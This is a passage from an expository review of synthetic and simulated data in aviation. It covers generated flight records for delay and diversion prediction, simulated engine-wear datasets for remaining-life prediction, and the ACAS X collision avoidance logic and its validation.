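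### Where generated records beat real ones

In several of the project's other experiments, predictors trained on generated records outperformed those trained on real ones. The delay results below come from about 61,000 flights to and from New York State in January 2023. The schedule results are in SynthAIr's *UC6*. The security results are in its *UC3* and come from 2,277 passengers at Rotterdam airport.

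| What the predictor estimates | Generator | R², trained on real records | R², trained on generated records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival delay, at take-off | TVAE | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| Arrival delay, at take-off | Gaussian copula | 0.86 | 0.66 |
| Arrival delay, to fill in a missing schedule | TVAE | −0.80 | 0.12 |
| Departure delay, to fill in a missing schedule | TVAE | −1.95 | −0.13 |
| Security waiting time, equal number of records | TVAE | −0.17 | −0.01 |
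| Security waiting time, 100 times as many records | TVAE | −0.17 | 0.14 |

The result in the first row is the most convincing. The average error was about 11 minutes with either real or generated data, although the predictors already had the departure delay, which makes the task easier. The copula did much worse, with an average error of 14.66 minutes against 9.48 for real data. It ran out of memory on larger samples and produced only about 2,400 usable flights, which Aly and Sharpanskykh blame for the higher error. That may be part of the reason, but the real-data baseline in that experiment apparently came from a sample of only 5,000 flights and did well.

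The schedule results are less impressive. Generated data cut the average error for departure delays from 27.53 to 15.27 minutes, but both R² values are negative, so always guessing the average delay would have been better. SynthAIr also reports an R² of 1.00 for the reconstructed departure times, but those times are spread over a whole month, so an error of half an hour hardly affects the score.

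The Rotterdam generator could not add information about passengers that was not in the 2,277 real records. The gain more likely arose because the predictor trained on real data fitted noise in a small dataset, and many smoother examples prevented this. A simpler predictor trained on the real passengers might have gained as much. SynthAIr describes training the generator on the passenger dataset but does not mention removing the test passengers first. If it did not remove them, the generated records may contain near-copies of the test cases.

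### Two thousand diversions from twenty

Suppose an airline has records of 20 diversions: 12 for thunderstorms, 5 for fog, 2 for medical emergencies and 1 for a technical fault. If a generator produces 2,000 diversions in the same proportions, about 100 will be for technical faults, all of them variations on one event. None of the 2,000 will involve a blocked runway, because none of the original 20 did. Even a cause behind 5% of all diversions has a 36% chance of being absent from a sample of 20.

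The larger number of records also makes estimates look more precise than they are. With 1 technical fault in 20 diversions, the true share could be between 0.1% and 25% (at 95% confidence). An analyst who treated the 2,000 generated records as independent would calculate a range of about 4% to 6%. An engineer can program a blocked runway or a failed engine into a physics simulator without having a record of one, but the result is only as accurate as the simulator.

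Generated records can still help with rare events in a more limited way. A classifier trained on 61,000 flights with 127 diversions can be right 99.8% of the time by never predicting one. Adding generated diversions makes missed diversions count for more in the training loss. Aly, Sharpanskykh and Hoekstra (2026) tested this on the New York data in *Generative augmentation of imbalanced flight records for flight diversion prediction*. They measured AP, here on a scale from 0 to 1, where random guessing would score about 0.002. Training on real records alone gave 0.066, and adding 1,000 generated diversions raised this to between 0.28 and 0.44, depending on the generator.

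This would be a large gain, but the test has a serious flaw. Aly and colleagues describe training the generators on all 127 diversions, including those they later used to test the classifier. Every generated diversion takes its tail number, which identifies the individual aircraft, from one of those 127, and the tail number is one of the classifier's inputs. The classifier could therefore learn from the generated records which aircraft were involved in the test diversions. The team also tuned each generator over 100 trials, based partly on the score on the test diversions. Some of the improvement may be real, but measuring how much would require setting aside the test diversions before training the generators.

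Using more months of real data would also have been a simpler way to get more diversions. The study used one month of flights from one state, taken from a public database of US domestic flights. At the same rate, a full year would contain about 1,500 real diversions, more than the 1,000 generated ones, and would include summer thunderstorms.

Even 1,500 records would not make up for missing information about causes. SynthAIr's *UC5* (2025) states that generated diversions cannot replace data on weather and congestion, which the records lack. Aly and colleagues describe an earlier predictor, by Dalmau and Gawinowski, trained on weather reports and 13.6 million European flights. It predicted 32% of diversions, and 82% of its warnings were correct. In a live trial, it predicted 70% of the diversions in extremely poor visibility but none in the groups linked to storms or aircraft equipment.

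### Sharing data and helping smaller airports

*Should I use Synthetic Data for That?* (2026) distinguishes between using synthetic data to share records and using it to enlarge a dataset. For flight records, the evidence for sharing is stronger. A company that received only flights generated by REaLTabFormer could build a delay predictor nearly as good as one built from the original records. The two predictors would also rely on almost the same columns. For departure delays, the similarity between their rankings of inputs was 0.99, compared with 0.67 when the copula generated the flights. This similarity shows that the same columns are useful for prediction. Ruocco and colleagues also present it as capturing causal structure, which it does not establish, because a column such as the scheduled hour can predict delays without causing them.

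Someone with access to the real records still has to train the generator. SynthAIr asked several airports for passenger data, but the data remained restricted, so it had to use a single set from Rotterdam. Murad and Ruocco's study shows that generated data could replace shared records, but because they used flight records from the data company OAG, it does not show whether airlines would agree to release generated data.

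To generate landing paths for airports with few recordings, *Learning to Land Anywhere* (2025) trained models on paths from Zürich and then on some from Dublin. The best type of model produced competitive paths with 5% of the Dublin data and matched the baseline with about 20%. Ruocco and colleagues also claim that 5%, about a week of landings, was enough to beat a model trained on all the Dublin data, but they support this stronger claim with one measure of distance between paths. The test used Dublin to represent a quiet airport, but Dublin is busy, and a week at a regional airport would provide far fewer landings. The models also had difficulty with rare patterns, which a small airport's own recordings are least likely to contain.

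### Copies and trade secrets

A generator can memorise real records and reproduce them. If only one airline flies a certain route at 6 a.m., a generated flight with the same route, time and delay may be a copy of the real flight. The usual check measures the distance to the closest record, which is how much each generated record differs from the most similar real one. SynthAIr's *Tabular Data Generation* also compares the generated records with real records left out of the generator's training. If generated flights are clearly closer to the training records than to those left out, the generator has probably memorised some of the training records.

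In the diversion study, the average distance between a real diversion and its nearest real neighbour was 1.53, measured in standard deviations across several columns. Aly and colleagues counted a generated record as a near-copy only if it was less than 0.05 from a real one, and none was. But the generator with the best prediction score produced a record 0.08 from a real one. The measure also covered only the numerical columns, so sharing a real diversion's tail number and airports did not reduce a generated flight's measured distance from it.

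Checking for copies also doesn't prevent generated data from revealing how late an airline's flights usually are at each airport, which may be what the airline most wants to hide. Accurate generated data reveals this even if no single record resembles a real one, and a generator is useful because it preserves such patterns. Removing the airline's name would help, but it would also remove one of the predictor's inputs.

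Ruocco and colleagues want formal privacy guarantees before anyone uses these methods to share regulated data. The best-known kind, differential privacy, limits how much any one record can affect the generator's output. That can protect a passenger or a single flight, but it would do little to hide an airline's average delay, which depends on thousands of flights.

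## Engine and structural failures that are rarely observed

Airlines record every diversion, so researchers can find more examples by collecting more months of data. This is much harder for engine failures because maintenance is meant to prevent them. Most public data on how airliner engines wear out therefore comes from a NASA simulator, and there is little published evidence on how well models developed with this simulated data work on real engines.

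### Replacing parts before they fail

Suppose an airline replaces a turbine part after 5,000 flights. Out of 100 such parts, 3 fail early and 97 are still working when they are removed. Statisticians call the records of those 97 censored data, because they show only that each part would have lasted longer than 5,000 flights. A model trained on the three failures alone would predict that every part fails before 5,000 flights. Statistical methods can use the other 97 records as lower limits, but those records contain no sensor readings from the last flights before a failure, because the parts were replaced before they failed.

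Manufacturers and operators also rarely share the failure data they have, partly because of possible legal consequences, according to Arias Chao, Kulkarni and colleagues (2021) in *Aircraft Engine Run-to-Failure Dataset under Real Flight Conditions for Prognostics and Diagnostics*.

Models in this field usually predict remaining useful life (RUL), the number of flights left before an engine reaches its end of life. If an engine will reach its end of life at flight 90, its RUL after flight 60 is 30. An engine can reach its end of life without breaking, for example because it runs too hot or comes too close to a surge (a breakdown of the airflow through a compressor).

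### Estimating wear that no sensor measures

Engineers often describe an engine's wear with ten numbers, the changes in efficiency and airflow capacity of five rotating parts: the fan, two compressors and two turbines. No sensor measures these directly. An engine model can compute the sensor readings y that a given state of wear x would produce in flight conditions c:

y = h(x, c)

A digital twin of a particular engine has to work backwards from the sensor readings to the engine's condition. In *Modeling Propagation of Gas Path Damage*, a 2007 paper from NASA and GE, Goebel, Qiu and colleagues searched for the loss of efficiency and flow that best explained the readings, then tracked how that loss changed over time.

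A Kalman filter, the classic method for this problem, updates its estimate as new readings arrive:

1. It starts from the previous estimate of wear.
2. It uses the engine model to compute the readings that this wear should produce in the current conditions.
3. It compares them with the actual readings.
4. It moves the estimate part of the way towards the wear that would explain the difference. The noisier the sensors, the smaller the step.

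Suppose a twin estimates a 2% loss of efficiency and predicts an exhaust temperature of 600°C, but the sensor shows 606°C. If each extra percent of loss adds 10 degrees, the difference suggests another 0.6%. A filter that corrects a fifth of the error each flight raises its estimate to 2.12%. Small corrections keep sensor noise from distorting the estimate, but they also make it slow to adjust after a repair. At this rate, about a third of the error would remain five flights after the repair.

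A bigger difficulty is that different states of wear can produce nearly the same readings. If a worn compressor and a worn turbine both add 10 degrees, engineers cannot tell from the temperature alone which one is worn. *A Machine Learning Framework for Turbofan Health Estimation via Inverse Problem Formulation* (Leyli-Abadi, Thil and colleagues, 2026) tries to recover all ten numbers from seven sensor readings. The researchers, some from the engine maker Safran, simulated over 500 engine histories, with maintenance that reversed 60 to 80% of the wear. A Kalman filter's average percentage error was 3% for the easiest of the ten numbers and 35% for the hardest. The low-pressure turbine was among the hardest parts to assess. The filter also drifted over time and had trouble after maintenance.

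The filter also had an advantage that no real twin has, because its engine model was the same program that had generated the data. A twin of a real engine with the same seven sensors would probably do worse. Leyli-Abadi and colleagues say they did not address the sim-to-real gap.

### How NASA's engines wear out

C-MAPSS (Commercial Modular Aero-Propulsion System Simulation) is NASA's program for simulating a large airliner engine, and researchers use the same name for the data it produced in 2008. In *Damage Propagation Modeling for Aircraft Engine Run-to-Failure Simulation*, Saxena, Goebel and colleagues (2008) gave each engine a random amount of initial wear, then made its losses of flow and efficiency grow exponentially without modeling a specific physical cause. NASA's *CMAPSS Jet Engine Simulated Data* lists four datasets, with a total of about 700 engines for training and 700 for testing.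 Each flight has a single snapshot of 21 sensor readings, and each dataset covers either one or six sets of flight conditions.

Arias Chao and colleagues replaced the snapshots with whole flights in the successor, N-CMAPSS, which has 128 engines. They generated each engine's life as follows:

1. Recorded flights supply the altitude, speed, throttle setting and air temperature at the fan. The source lists 352 flights, all by one aircraft.
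2. Each part starts with a small random amount of wear and then loses a little more on every flight.
3. A fault begins once a part has handled more energy than a randomly drawn limit. Longer flights reach the limit sooner. In three example engines, the fault began after 19 long flights, 24 medium ones or 36 short ones.
4. From then on, damage grows like exp(atᵇ) − 1, where t is the number of flights, and a and b are random. With the middle values, a = 0.002 and b = 1.5, the damage after 40 flights is ten times the damage after 10.
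5. The engine's life ends when it uses up any one of four margins, three against surge and one against overheating, or when it passes 100 flights.
6. The program adds random noise to the sensor readings. The team had no real data from which to measure the noise, so it chose a level in line with published figures.

The "real flight conditions" in the dataset's title are therefore only the four inputs in the first step. The wear, the start of the fault, the end of life and the noise on the engine sensors are invented. The simulated engines also age much faster than real ones, which last for thousands of flights. The dataset includes only faults that change flow or efficiency, and it has no vibration or oil-debris sensors, which could reveal other kinds of damage.

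Henry, Dogga and colleagues (2026) point out in *An Interpretable Fuzzy Tree for Turbofan Remaining Useful Life* that every N-CMAPSS engine has at least one deteriorating part and eventually fails, and that wear never reverses. A model that knows an engine's age could do quite well by learning that these engines rarely last much beyond 100 flights, but that would be useless to an airline. The researchers left age out of their model's inputs.

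### Why recent scores are hard to compare

Scores from before 2025 are mainly of historical interest, and newer ones are difficult to compare. *CruiseBench* (Cheng and Miao, 2026) reports a typical error (RMSE) of 3.46 flights on N-CMAPSS, while Henry and colleagues report 11.51. Much of the difference may come from how each team defined the correct values.

Many researchers cap RUL because an engine shows little sign of trouble early in its life. For the first N-CMAPSS dataset, Cheng and Miao set the cap at 38 flights, so an engine with 80 flights left counts as having 38. The ten engines in that dataset last about 89 flights on average. A model that always guessed the average RUL would have an error of about 26 flights without the cap and about 12 with it. Henry and colleagues used a different cap, and their R² of 0.735 implies that always guessing the average would give an error of about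 22 in their test. Both models are clearly better than guessing, but their errors of 3.46 and 11.51 can't be compared directly.

Cheng and Miao list fifteen other studies that differ in their engines, sampling rates and inputs. One gave its model the simulator's hidden wear values, which no real engine can provide.

Papers on transfer learning also often test only on simulated engines. *Deep Domain Adaptation for Turbofan Engine Remaining Useful Life Prediction* (2025) compares domain adaptation methods using only C-MAPSS and N-CMAPSS, and *Causal Inference based Transfer Learning with LLMs* (2025) uses the same two sources. *Predictive Maintenance* (2026) presents a remaining-life predictor for combat aircraft engines as highly reliable, but its error of 13.28 flights was measured on data from C-MAPSS, which simulates a commercial engine.

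A more useful test within simulation is to leave one kind of fault out of the training data. When Henry and colleagues did this, the error in predicted engine life was between 10 and 13 flights for most datasets but 19.59 for the one with isolated fan faults. Fan wear was hard to identify from the average cruise readings their model used, so it kept predicting a long life while the engines wore out.

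### Predicting too long or too short a life

An airline that relies on an underestimate of an engine's remaining life removes the engine early, losing useful flights and paying for work it did not yet need. An overestimate can let the engine reach the end of its life in service.

Suppose four engines each have 30 flights left, and the airline removes each engine 5 flights before its predicted end of life. Three models have the same average error of 8 flights:

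| Model | Predicted RUL of the four engines | Asymmetric score | Useful flights lost | Engines that reach end of life in service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 22, 22, 22, 22 | 7.4 | 52 | 0 |
| B | 38, 38, 38, 38 | 8.9 | 0 | 4 |
| C | 30, 30, 30, 62 | 27.5 | 15 | 1 |

Models A and B also have the same RMSE, yet A only wastes flights while B misses the end of life of every engine.

Arias Chao and colleagues recommend using the asymmetric score alongside RMSE. An error of d flights adds exp(d/13) to the score if the prediction is too short and exp(d/10) if it is too long, and lower totals are better. The score penalises long predictions more, but model B's total is only 20% higher than model A's. Model C has by far the worst score because of one very large error, although it misses only one engine. An airline would learn more from counting missed engines and lost flights under its own removal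 rule.

Model B would be safe if the airline removed engines 10 flights before their predicted end of life instead of 5. But the airline would have to know that the predictions were 8 flights too long, which it could learn only from engines that reached their end of life or from inspections that measured their wear.

### From simulated engines to real ones

No one appears to have published a test of whether a life predictor trained on C-MAPSS or N-CMAPSS works on real airliner engines that ran to failure. The closest evidence comes from Safran Aircraft Engines, where a method that worked on N-CMAPSS had problems with real recordings. *Unsupervised Modeling of Progressive Wear in Aircraft Engines for Predictive Maintenance* (Madane, Lacaille and colleagues, 2025) describes a generative model that learns from unworn engines. The model computes what a healthy engine's sensors would show in given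 flight conditions, and the team treats the difference from the actual readings as a sign of wear.

In N-CMAPSS, this difference stayed nearly constant throughout a flight, so adding one number per sensor to the healthy readings reproduced those of the worn engine. In real engines, the difference changed during the flight, so one number per sensor was not enough. The team therefore divided each flight into the periods before, during and after cruise, and trained a small correction network for each engine. This reduced the error in exhaust gas temperature by 14% before and during cruise and by 16% afterwards.

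As Madane and colleagues describe it, the correction seems to use readings from the same flight it corrects. If so, the improvement shows how well the method describes a past flight, not how well it predicts the next one. The team also had no measurements of actual wear to compare with its estimates. But in one engine, the temperature difference fell gradually and then jumped back four times, and the jumps coincided with known maintenance. This pattern, which N-CMAPSS lacks, is good evidence that the method responds to wear.

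The Safran results are some of the most direct published evidence from a manufacturer, but they do not include predictions of remaining life. Henry and colleagues mention an earlier system that monitored an airline's CFM56 engines using one cruise snapshot per flight. It detected faults with expert-written rules and did not predict remaining life either.

Engine makers also promote digital twins of engines in service. A company's statement can show that it offers such a product, but outsiders can't judge the twin's accuracy without knowing how many engines it covered, what mechanics found in the engines it flagged and which faults it missed. Even the company may not know whether a warning was right. If it removes an engine because of a warning, nobody sees whether the engine would have failed, so mechanics have to inspect the engine to check the warning.

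### Real faults in a less critical system

Real examples are easier to collect for systems that airlines can repair after a fault. In *Pneuma*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) published records of 71,451 flights by Airbus A320s and A321s and Boeing 777s and 787s, with faults confirmed in maintenance logs. The team, which included China Southern Airlines, covered nine combinations of aircraft type and fault in bleed-air systems, which usually take compressed air from the engines for other parts of the aircraft.

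The models had to distinguish the last 100 flights before a fault from normal flights. Each model's alarm threshold was set so that it caught at least 10% of the pre-fault flights, and its score was the percentage of its alarms that were correct. The best model averaged 60% across the nine combinations, ranging from 29% for the 787's cabin air compressor to 100% for a sensing line on the A320. The best model trained only on normal flights averaged 23%.

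These results are probably optimistic, because Lin and colleagues left out data from 100 to 500 flights before a fault, when early symptoms may be faint. A system in service would have to judge those flights too. False alarms are already a problem. Henry and colleagues cite an estimate that mechanics find nothing wrong in about one in six reported faults.

All of these models learned from real data, so the study does not measure a sim-to-real gap. But developers could now train a model on simulated bleed-air faults and test it on these records, which would test transfer much better than moving from C-MAPSS to N-CMAPSS.

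### Locating damage in a metal beam

Structural damage is also rare in operational data, but engineers can imitate it in a laboratory. *Train on Synthetic*, a 2024 conference paper from the German Aerospace Center by Conen, Raddatz and Wende, used a 550-millimetre aluminium beam clamped at one end as a simple stand-in for a wing. Three sensors measured how much the beam's surface stretched or compressed under loads of 0, 0.5 and 1 kilogram.

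Cutting real cracks would have required many beams, so the team pushed a metal bar, 3 or 5 millimetres wide, against the beam's underside at different positions. The bar makes the beam stiffer at that point, whereas a crack would weaken it, so even complete success would not have shown that the method can find cracks.

The team planned 2,345 simulated cases, though some simulations with the bar near the clamp failed. The physical experiment had about 90 cases with the bar and three without it.

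The models had reported accuracies of at least 99.8% in telling damaged from undamaged beams when trained on virtual data and tested on physical data, but the physical experiment had so few undamaged cases that labelling every beam as damaged would be about 97% accurate. One of the reported accuracies, 99.96%, cannot come from the physical cases alone, since a single mistake among the 93 cases would lower the accuracy to 98.9%. The study therefore provides little evidence that the models can recognise an undamaged beam.

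Locating the bar was a harder test. These are the results for one of the models, a polynomial regression:

| Training data | Test data | R² | Average error in position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtual | Virtual | 0.98 | 12 mm |
| Physical | Physical | 0.98 | 14 mm |
| Virtual | Physical | −5.10 | 261 mm |

An error of 261 millimetres is almost half the length of the beam. If the bar were equally likely to be anywhere along the beam, always guessing the middle would give an average error of about 138 millimetres. The best of the four models trained on virtual data still had an average error of 156 millimetres on the physical beam.

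The small physical dataset was enough to train an accurate model, so the sensor readings contained the necessary information. The relationship between strain and position must therefore have differed between the virtual and physical beams. Conen and colleagues found such differences when they compared the two datasets, but could not tell which dataset was wrong. The bar may have moved or compressed slightly under the beam, or the simulation may have been too simple. They had not yet tried domain adaptation beyond rescaling the data.

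A sensible next step would be to measure the physical beam's strains with the bar at a few known positions and adjust the simulation to match. If the model then located the bar correctly at other positions, the simulation's settings would probably have been at fault. If no realistic adjustment made the strains match, the team would have to look for errors in the test stand or physics missing from the simulation.

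## Collision avoidance designed on simulated encounters

Mid-air collisions are even rarer than engine failures and cannot be reproduced in a laboratory, so designers of collision avoidance systems have long relied on simulated encounters. For ACAS X, the newest family of these systems, a computer also derived the core decision logic from a probabilistic model of how aircraft and pilots behave.

Large airliners carry an older system, TCAS II (Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System). It queries the transponders of nearby aircraft by radio and uses the replies to track their distance, height and rough direction. If another aircraft becomes a threat, the crew first get a traffic alert, a prompt to look for it, and, if the danger grows, a resolution advisory, an instruction such as "climb" or "level off" that they must follow at once. If both aircraft have TCAS II, the two units coordinate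 their advisories so that one aircraft goes up and the other down.

TCAS follows fixed rules. It estimates the time to the closest approach and compares it with a threshold, which rises from 15 seconds at low altitude to 35 at high altitude. Engineers wrote the rules by hand over many years, and according to *Model-Based Optimization of Airborne Collision Avoidance Logic* (2010), the justification for some of them has been lost.

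### A table computed backwards

Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos (2012), in *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, name noisy sensors and variable pilots among the reasons why such systems are hard to build. ACAS X includes both in its calculations. Its designers used dynamic programming, which works as follows:

1. Engineers divide all possible situations into a grid of states. A state combines the height difference, both aircraft's vertical speeds and the time to closest approach.
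2. They specify the probability of moving from each state to every other state in the next second under each advisory, allowing for slow pilots and unexpected manoeuvres.
3. They assign a high cost to a near collision and lower costs to advisories, since unnecessary ones disturb pilots and controllers.
4. The computer starts at the closest approach and works backwards. For each state s and advisory a, it calculates the expected total cost Q(s, a) = C(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) × V(s′), where C is the immediate cost, P is the probability of reaching state s′, and V(s′) is the lowest cost available from there.
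5. In flight, the tracking program estimates how likely each state is. The system averages the stored costs over the likely states and picks the cheapest advisory.

Suppose a near collision carries a penalty of 1,000 and a climb advisory carries a penalty of 10. In state A, the risk of a near collision is 3% without an advisory and 0.1% with one. The expected penalty is 30 for doing nothing and 10 + 1 = 11 for climbing, so climbing is better. In state B, the risk without an advisory is 0.5%, so doing nothing has an expected penalty of 5 and is better. One second earlier, the aircraft have a 20% chance of reaching A and an 80% chance of reaching B. Waiting then has an expected penalty of 0.2 × 11 + 0.8 × 5 = 6.2, less than the 10 for an immediate advisory, so the system waits.

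ACAS X uses dynamic programming, in which a computer finds the best decisions for a model and a set of penalties that engineers have given it. Some sources describe this as machine learning because dynamic programming belongs to the same family of methods as reinforcement learning, but the computer does not use a neural network or learn from examples of good decisions.

The table is also only part of the system. Stroeve reports in *Stochastic Dynamic Agent-based Modelling for Evaluation of ACAS and DAA Systems* that the standard for the airliner version, ACAS Xa, defines 362 algorithms over 489 pages, plus 80 megabytes of tables. Some of these algorithms add rules to the table, such as a ban on "descend" advisories close to the ground. The standard leaves out the probabilistic model and the penalties used to compute the tables. Outside researchers can therefore test the finished system, but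 they cannot recompute the tables or see how the designers weighed a collision against a nuisance alert.

### Neural networks that imitate the tables

The tables for ACAS Xu, the version for large drones, take up 5 gigabytes. Researchers have trained small neural networks to reproduce an early version of the tables in far less memory. These networks are well known because developers of verification software use them as a test case, but the standard specifies tables rather than these networks.

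A network only approximates its table. Where the table scores "turn left" at 50.0 and "turn right" at 50.3, an error of half a point can reverse the advice. This may do no harm in a single second, since the two choices are almost equally good, but repeated switching could. Verification software can prove that a network never gives a certain answer in a certain range of situations, but such a proof doesn't show that the model behind the original table was right.

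### From radar tracks to simulated encounters

To test the finished logic, designers need encounters in realistic proportions. They get them from an encounter model, which the UK airspace twin still lacks. Building and using one takes five steps:

1. Researchers search radar recordings for aircraft that passed near each other.
2. They describe each encounter by its altitude, the angle between the aircraft, their speeds, turns and climbs, and how far apart they were at the closest point.
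3. They fit a Bayesian network, which stores the probability of each feature given a few others. If 30% of encounters happen at low altitude and an aircraft is climbing in 40% of those, the model produces low encounters with a climbing aircraft 12% of the time.
4. They draw millions of new encounters from the network and turn each into two flight paths.
5. They simulate every encounter twice, once without a collision avoidance system and once with it. In the second run, the advisories change the flight paths, so this is a closed-loop test.

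Lincoln Laboratory, the MIT research centre that helped develop both TCAS and ACAS X, built separate US models for encounters in which air traffic control had intervened and those in which it had not. A third kind of model covers gliders, balloons and other aircraft that often have no transponder.

Like the generators of flight records described earlier, an encounter model recombines features of recorded events. This approach is better justified for near collisions than for diversions, because a near collision depends mostly on geometry, and moving two ordinary flight paths closer together produces a plausible one. The model is less reliable in representing human behaviour. Most recorded pairs of aircraft passed safely, often because a controller or pilot had acted in time, and people may behave differently in the cases where nobody did.

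### The risk ratio

A near mid-air collision is an encounter in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other. Lincoln Laboratory estimates that about one in ten would be an actual collision. The main safety measure is the risk ratio:

risk ratio = probability of a near mid-air collision with the system ÷ probability without it

Suppose 10,000 out of a million simulated encounters end in a near collision without a collision avoidance system. With the system, 700 of these still do, and so do 100 others that would have been safe if nobody had manoeuvred. The risk ratio is 800/10,000 = 0.08, so the system removes 92% of the risk. The 100 new cases matter because a system can have a good risk ratio and still cause some collisions.

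Designers can calculate the ratio without knowing how often encounters happen, because the encounter rate cancels out. However, the ratio still depends on the mix of encounters. If a system handles straight flight perfectly but sudden climbs badly, its ratio gets worse as sudden climbs become more common.

The published comparisons favour ACAS Xa over TCAS. FAA studies found that it improved safety by 20% and cut alerts by 65%. If TCAS had a risk ratio of 0.10, a 20% improvement would lower it to 0.08. In Europe, the *European ACAS Xa CP1 validation report* found about 60% fewer resolution advisories and, when pilots followed their advisories, a safety benefit of 16 to 24%. However, between 5,000 and 13,500 feet, ACAS Xa did slightly worse than TCAS in encounters where both aircraft had a collision avoidance system.

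### Simulating rare encounters more often

If designers drew encounters in their natural proportions, they would spend nearly all their computing time on harmless ones. They can instead draw dangerous encounters more often than they occur and correct for this afterwards, a method called importance sampling. Each simulated encounter x gets the weight

w(x) = p(x)/q(x)

where p is its probability in the encounter model and q is its probability in the altered sample. The estimated risk is the sum of the weights of all encounters that end in a near collision, divided by the number of encounters simulated.

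Suppose one encounter in 10,000 is of a dangerous type, and the system fails in 5% of those and never in the rest. The true risk is 0.0001 × 0.05, or 5 in a million. A million ordinary draws would contain about 100 dangerous encounters and 5 failures, though by chance the count could easily be 2 or 9. If half of the million draws are instead made dangerous, there will be about 25,000 failures. Each has a weight of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002, so the weighted total is about 5, which gives the same estimate of 5 in a million but with a chance error below 1%.

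That precision applies only to the model. If the dangerous type actually occurs once in 2,000 encounters, the true risk is five times the estimate, and running more simulations will not reveal the error. An encounter that the model treats as impossible has a weight of zero. MGHPCC's *ACAS X*, a page from the computing centre that hosted some of the work, mentions billions of virtual flight hours, but the number of hours is not evidence that the encounter model is right.

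A mathematical proof doesn't depend on how common each encounter is, but it does need other assumptions. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer, 2021) points out that earlier analyses of TCAS and ACAS X severely restricted how the other aircraft could manoeuvre, which limits how far their guarantees apply to real traffic.

### Tuned to the simulator?

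The designers of ACAS X simulated a version, adjusted its cost function and simulated it again. In *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System* (2013), Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson used this process to seek acceptable operation as well as safety. Stroeve, a researcher at the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre, warns that it can fit the system to the simulator's simplifications.

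The usual studies simplified errors in measured height by simulating each encounter once with perfect altimeters and then adding a random error to the final distance between the aircraft. In reality, the error is there from the start and can change the advisory. In one encounter that Stroeve simulated, ACAS Xa with perfect sensors first told a descending aircraft to keep descending and then reversed to "climb", and the aircraft passed 1,376 feet apart. With small sensor errors, it sometimes issued "increase descent" instead, which led to a near collision.

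Stroeve then compared the two methods on four sets of 50,000 encounters. The table gives the increase in the estimated probability of a near collision when the altimeter errors were present throughout the simulation instead of added at the end:

| Type of encounter | TCAS II | ACAS Xa |
|---|---|---|
| Straight flight | 0% | 0% |
| Turns only | 5.6% | 63% |
| Changes in climb or descent only | 8.0% | 20% |
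| Both | 5.8% | 10% |

The usual method therefore underestimated the risk for both systems, and more so for ACAS Xa. Stroeve suggests that the designers of ACAS Xa may have tuned it too closely to simulations that added the errors afterwards.

The 63% increase is less serious than it looks, because ACAS Xa started with a much lower risk than TCAS in turning encounters, so even a small absolute increase is a large percentage. The result for changes in climb or descent is better evidence of a weakness, because sensor errors also added more absolute risk there for ACAS Xa than for TCAS. These results show where the logic is fragile, but they can't be converted into a risk per flight, because all of the encounters would have ended in a near collision without a system and Stroeve did not weight them by how often they occur.

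### Five seconds in simulation

ICAO defines the standard pilot model used in these simulations. The simulated pilot starts to respond 5 seconds after the first advisory and 2.5 seconds after any later one, and accelerates vertically at 0.25 g, or at 0.35 g when the advisory is reversed or strengthened.

The delay matters most at low altitude, where there is the least warning. Suppose two aircraft are at the same height and one is told to climb at 1,500 feet per minute, 15 seconds before they meet. After a 5-second delay, it will be about 210 feet higher than the other when they pass. After a 10-second delay, it will be only about 85 feet higher, which counts as a near collision if they are within 500 feet horizontally.

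Real pilots often do not behave like the standard pilot model. Eurocontrol's *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs* (2022) used radar recordings from the busiest part of European airspace. The study covered 1,184 resolution advisories over 12 months, according to FlightGlobal. IFATCA, the international controllers' federation, reported that pilots followed only 38% of them correctly and manoeuvred in the opposite direction in 34%. By 12 seconds after the advisory, many more pilots were complying, but almost a third of the advisories were still not flown correctly.

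These figures do not mean that TCAS fails two times out of three. Radar shows an aircraft's height only every few seconds, so it measures a pilot's response imprecisely. Also, 64% of the advisories were "level off", which crews typically get when they climb quickly towards an assigned height just below another aircraft. Most of those crews would have levelled off in time anyway. It is less clear how pilots respond when a collision is imminent, because such cases are rare.

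The following calculation shows how much compliance could matter. It uses invented risk ratios for TCAS of 0.02 if both pilots follow their advisories, 0.15 if only one does and 1 if neither does. For ACAS Xa, the first two are 20% and 47% lower, in line with the European validation report, which found a benefit of about 47% when one pilot did not respond. The calculation also assumes that each pilot complies independently of the other.

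| Share of pilots who follow advisories | Risk ratio with TCAS | Risk ratio with ACAS Xa |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.02 | 0.016 |
| 90% | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| 70% | 0.16 | 0.13 |
| 38% | 0.46 | 0.42 |

At 70% pilot compliance, replacing TCAS with ACAS Xa would remove about a fifth of the remaining risk, while keeping TCAS and raising compliance to 90% would remove two-thirds. In *What Matters in the Effectiveness of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems*, Stroeve (2023) similarly found through simulation that whether pilots respond matters much more than which of the two systems they use. IATA/EUROCONTROL's *Assessment of Pilot Responses to RA* calls pilot response the most important single factor in how well TCAS performs.

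The usual studies account for poor compliance by combining runs in which both pilots respond normally with runs in which one does not respond at all. They would therefore miss the effect of late responses, which can be worse than none. In another of Stroeve's simulated encounters, two descending aircraft with ACAS Xa passed 659 feet apart when both pilots responded normally and 450 feet apart when one ignored the advisories. When that pilot responded slowly instead, the manoeuvre began just as the system reversed its advice, and the aircraft nearly collided.

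### No service record for ACAS Xa

The industry standard for ACAS Xa was ready in 2018. More than seven years later, no airline was using the system, according to the NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), the US accident investigators' report on the Washington collision of January 2025. Boeing and Airbus would not install a system they could not certify for European airspace, and Europe did not accept the standard until March 2025. The FAA stopped certifying new TCAS designs in 2022, but manufacturers can go on making the existing ones, and airlines don't have to switch.

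The validation gap for ACAS Xa is therefore unknown, and crews cannot stage enough encounters in flight tests to measure it.

TCAS has been in service since the 1990s. Although engineers have revised its logic to reduce them, crews still get resolution advisories when another aircraft climbs or descends quickly towards a level 1,000 feet above or below their own. Crews also get advisories when pilots are keeping apart by sight, at distances that are normal for that procedure but that TCAS treats as dangerous. Pilots and controllers often regard such advisories as a nuisance.

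### Replaying the Washington collision

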